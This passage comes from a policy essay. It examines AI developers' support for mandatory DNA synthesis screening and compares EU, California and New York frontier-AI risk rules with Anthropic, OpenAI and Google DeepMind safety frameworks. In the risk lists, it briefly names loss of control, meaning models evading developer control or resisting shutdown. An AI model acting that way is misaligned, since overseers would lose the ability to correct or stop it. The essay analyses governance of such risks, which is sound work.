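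| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Everyone selling DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Audits and surprise tests | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | No one, because the standards are voluntary | No enforcement | Passed by the House, then sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |

The annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass smaller measures, has not offered an obvious way to pass a screening mandate. In its August summary of the main biotechnology provisions in the House and Senate versions, NSCEB listed prize competitions, industrial funding, a review of military specifications and a briefing on shelf-stable blood, but nothing on screening. By mid-November, NTI was urging sponsors to combine the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with H.R. 10197 and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in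 January 2027, later than the letter's signatories had wanted.

### Real concern or cheap credit

The companies' request fits the view that they were worried about biological weapons. The government had let its own deadline pass, its newest AI order concerned hacking, and no official is known to have asked the developers to campaign for screening. A company that worked on biological safeguards only to satisfy officials would have had little reason to press for more than those officials were asking.

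Signing a letter costs almost nothing, unlike running classifiers. DNA sellers and their customers would pay for compulsory screening, while the AI companies got credit for acting responsibly. Screening might also reduce pressure to regulate AI models, if lawmakers concluded that the best time to stop an attacker was when they ordered DNA.

The request also carried little political risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, quotes Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation calling it "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". The Trump administration had already endorsed screening for federally funded research. The companies were asking for a broader and stricter version of a policy the administration supported, a position that would appeal to any company that wants to look responsible.

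Much of the DNA synthesis industry wanted the law, which weakens the charge that the AI executives who called for it were pushing their companies' costs onto another industry. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. Their support does not prove that the bill is good policy, since they have a commercial motive: a law would make their less careful competitors pay for screening too.

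Anthropic also did not use screening as a substitute for its own safeguards. Six days after the letter appeared, the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, which made the model less useful to paying users. Amodei had asked senators for mandatory tests of AI models in 2023, and Anthropic proposed a policy covering its own industry in the same month as the letter. OpenAI had also been paying for biological safeguards for at least a year. The charge that a signatory sought easy credit is harder to dismiss if the signatory's company has weaker safeguards. Google's safeguards were among those that failed in FAR.AI's test that July, although Google DeepMind's chief executive had signed the letter and the company later endorsed the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

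The absence of AI rules from the letter is also weak evidence of evasion. The organisers had assembled people with very different opinions about AI, and a demand to regulate models would probably have driven some of them away. Ben Brooks, a signatory at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described the group as "unusual bedfellows" united on an "important and tractable issue" (quoted in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026). Lawmakers can easily understand a rule that sellers must check what they ship, and this probably influenced which biological measure the developers promoted, though not necessarily whether they worried about biology.

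### Who was asking whom

This demand came only partly from the developers. Biosecurity specialists had argued for screening for many years, the Senate bill was already four months old, and think tanks organised the letter. The signatories included Esvelt, who had helped to alarm the White House in 2023, and the director of SecureBio. The letter's claim that AI systems outperform virologists on difficult laboratory questions is probably based on a SecureBio test. Both co-founders of Sentinel Bio also signed, and the Institute for Progress published Sentinel's strategy for securing the DNA supply chain the same month.

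The same small community of specialists had thus advised developers, alarmed officials and then recruited the developers to press Congress. This supports the view that shared advisers persuaded both sides, though it does not show whether the advisers were right about the danger. It is also a reason not to assume that companies are complying with the government whenever their priorities match official policy. If Congress passes a screening law in 2027, someone who looks only at the law's date could mistake the developers' earlier support for a response to it.

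The developers' influence on the government was also limited. The November policy came five months after their letter, but Trump had ordered it in May 2025, and none of the published accounts credits the letter with hastening it. The signatories had also asked for screening to cover private buyers, which the policy did not do. Six months after the letter, American law still allows a company to sell synthetic DNA to a private customer without screening the order.

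## European and American state laws that list several dangers

Europe and California now require frontier developers to deal with several dangers, and neither gives biology legal priority. If developers built safeguards mainly to satisfy officials, their work on the other listed dangers should be catching up with their work on biology.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

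Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
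- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

CBRN comes first in the Code's list of four risks, as it did in Biden's executive order, but the order has no legal effect. For each listed risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also run state-of-the-art tests and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. A signatory may use another standard for any further risk it identifies if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four listed risks, so manipulation needs measurable tiers just as biological weapons do.

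The duty to add safeguards is less uniform. A developer must add them, or hold back the model, only if it finds a risk unacceptable by criteria it writes itself. It could therefore follow the Code and still protect much more heavily against one danger than another.

### Catastrophe in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers fewer dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight. The last category covers only cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault,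 extortion or theft if a person committed them.

California's list does not include manipulation. A model that helped swing an election would not meet the definition unless it also contributed to deaths or property losses on that scale in one of those three ways.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 she signed an amended version that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

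### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine puts the New York law's maximum penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations.

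The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

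The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. But its AI Office prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues", according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how hard it has pressed companies on each danger.

### Three developers against the European list

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two frameworks, one voluntary and one written to meet legal requirements. The differences between a company's two frameworks help show which dangers it covers by choice.

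Anthropic (2026) says its voluntary policy now sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research in key fields such as AI. The policy used to cover nuclear and radiological weapons too, but Anthropic has narrowed it to the two kinds of weapon it worries about most. Anthropic's legal framework, which it shows regulators, still covers all four kinds, along with cyberattacks and manipulation.

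OpenAI published its legal framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind has a single framework, last updated in April 2026.

The table compares these frameworks with the European list, adding safeguards that the companies have described elsewhere.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
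|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Thresholds, regular tests and dedicated classifiers | Thresholds, regular tests and dedicated safeguards, mainly for biology and chemistry | Two thresholds and regular tests, with safeguards required once a model reaches either |
| Cyber offence | Tiers in the legal framework only, but regular tests and dedicated classifiers | Thresholds, regular tests and dedicated safeguards | One threshold and regular tests, with safeguards required once a model reaches it |
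| Loss of control | Thresholds and regular tests, with safeguards described in risk reports | Thresholds, mostly exploratory, and regular tests, with no dedicated safeguard named in the legal framework | Thresholds and regular tests, with extra monitoring if the remaining risk is too high |
| Harmful manipulation | Tiers and assessment in the legal framework only, with no dedicated safeguard named | No threshold or regular test before release, but monitoring afterwards | One exploratory threshold and tests with human participants, with safeguards required if a model reaches it |

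All three companies treat CBRN at least as thoroughly as any other danger, and within CBRN they prioritise biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, gives biological tests priority because of "the higher potential severity of biological threats". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a lower set of thresholds for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. The company applied them to CBRN and misalignment, and left cyber and manipulation with only the higher threshold. CBRN thus gained an extra threshold eight months after Europe began to require work on all four dangers.

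The law has influenced companies' wording. OpenAI's definitions of CBRN and cyber risk follow the Code almost word for word, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the Code's technical term "model-independent information".

A written threshold may still be hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI's thresholds at the time were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. This included its thresholds for biology, so a company may fall short of the Code's demand for measurable tiers in biology as well as in manipulation.

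Comparing documents is also a poor way to judge how well a safeguard works. The AI Security Institute found that one model's biological safeguards lasted far longer than another of its safeguards. That finding dates from December 2025, before penalties under any of these laws were in force, so it cannot show whether the laws have since narrowed the gap.

### How developers have treated manipulation

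OpenAI once treated manipulation as a leading danger. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Europe adopted a similar list a year and a half later. OpenAI planned to build tests for each category and publish the level of risk before and after it added safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a listed danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria cover practicality as well as harm, so a severe danger can be left out because it is hard to measure.

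The European Code was still a draft when OpenAI made this change. Three months later, the final version included manipulation among its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI signed it. Manipulation then reappeared in OpenAI's legal framework, but the company calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before it.

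This appears to fall short of the Code, which requires both tiers and tests for manipulation. However, OpenAI's public document is a summary, and the Code gives the AI Office access to the full version, which may contain more.

OpenAI also changed the definition. The Code's version includes a model that gradually changes the mind of one person who makes high-stakes decisions over a long conversation. OpenAI's version emphasises influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring is better suited to campaigns, which leave a pattern across accounts, than to a single persuasive conversation.

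Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The timing suggests that this could be a response to the Code, but some of the work probably began earlier, since Google DeepMind could hardly have created the tests from nothing in two months. The threshold is still marked exploratory in the April 2026 version.

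Anthropic's change was smaller and came later. When Anthropic announced its legal framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it listed CBRN, cyber, sabotage and loss-of-control risks. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission gained its power to impose fines, it had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework. This looks like a response to European demand, though its voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

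### Why the treatment is unequal

Developers give severity as one reason for their priorities. Google DeepMind argues that manipulation would do harm more slowly than other dangers and that society could defend itself, whereas defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build. This is a plausible reason to put pandemics first, but a less convincing reason to do little about manipulation, since people may not notice that a model is influencing them until after an election or a decision.

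The ranking of dangers also depends on what counts as harm. OpenAI's legal framework uses California's figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, as examples of severe harm. By that measure, an engineered virus is a far more severe danger than an influence campaign. European law also counts damage to fundamental rights and to society, and a company that gave such damage equal weight would have more reason to invest in work on manipulation risks.

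Manipulation is also harder to define and to block. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for companies trying to follow the Code. It has a quite precise cyber tier, which a model reaches by succeeding half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For biology, METR pointed to models whose developers had already turned on safeguards as a precaution. For manipulation, it left a note that someone should define a measurable tier. METR sells no chatbot and had no commercial reason to leave that part unfinished.

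Signatories have also struggled to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they discussed how to do so with the Commission. Blocking harmful manipulation is difficult too, because advertisers, campaigners and charities have legitimate reasons to ask for persuasive writing.

But the difficulty of measuring manipulation does not fully explain OpenAI's choice. Loss of control is also hard to measure, yet OpenAI has written tiers for it, most of which it calls exploratory, and estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. It has done neither for manipulation, though it planned tests and risk levels for persuasion in 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold and human studies also show that a company can at least make a start on manipulation.

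Developers may also pay more attention to national-security agencies than to other regulators. CAISI, for example, names biosecurity and cybersecurity among its priorities but not manipulation. Again, this does not explain loss of control well, since all three developers set thresholds for it although CAISI's 2025 remit did not mention it either. Developers also have reason to pay attention to the Commission, which can now impose much larger fines than California can.

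California's law covers loss of control but not manipulation. OpenAI has tiers for the three dangers that both laws cover, but none for manipulation, which only the European law covers. OpenAI may be responding more to California than to the EU. A simpler explanation is that the company and California's legislators started with similar ideas about which dangers matter. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months before California's governor signed SB 53, and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that it formalised practices "responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

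SB 53 is therefore a poor test of official influence, because it required work that developers were largely doing already. Most of the dangers on the European list are poor tests for the same reason. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it singled out CBRN among the catastrophic risks to assess, although the Code gives the other three the same status. Manipulation is the most useful test, because it is the only danger on the list that none of the three companies' frameworks included when the Code appeared.

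Official demand seems to have changed what developers write about manipulation more than it has changed their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic added manipulation to the frameworks they wrote for regulators but left it out of their voluntary ones. Google DeepMind went further by setting a threshold and adding new tests, but none of the three has announced a safeguard specifically for manipulation that is comparable to the biological classifiers. This suggests that legal demand alone is not enough to produce investment. It does not show whether developers held back because they considered manipulation less severe or because they did not know how to block it, since they consider biological threats more severe and also know more about how to block them.

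Timing also limits the test. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and a company may wait to see what a regulator insists on before paying for a new safeguard. That could explain why work on manipulation is still thin, but not why biology was ahead before the laws took effect. If the AI Office starts to insist on measurable tiers for manipulation, OpenAI's response will provide further evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, under the company's framework, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI cannot give a similar warning about manipulation until it has a threshold for that risk.
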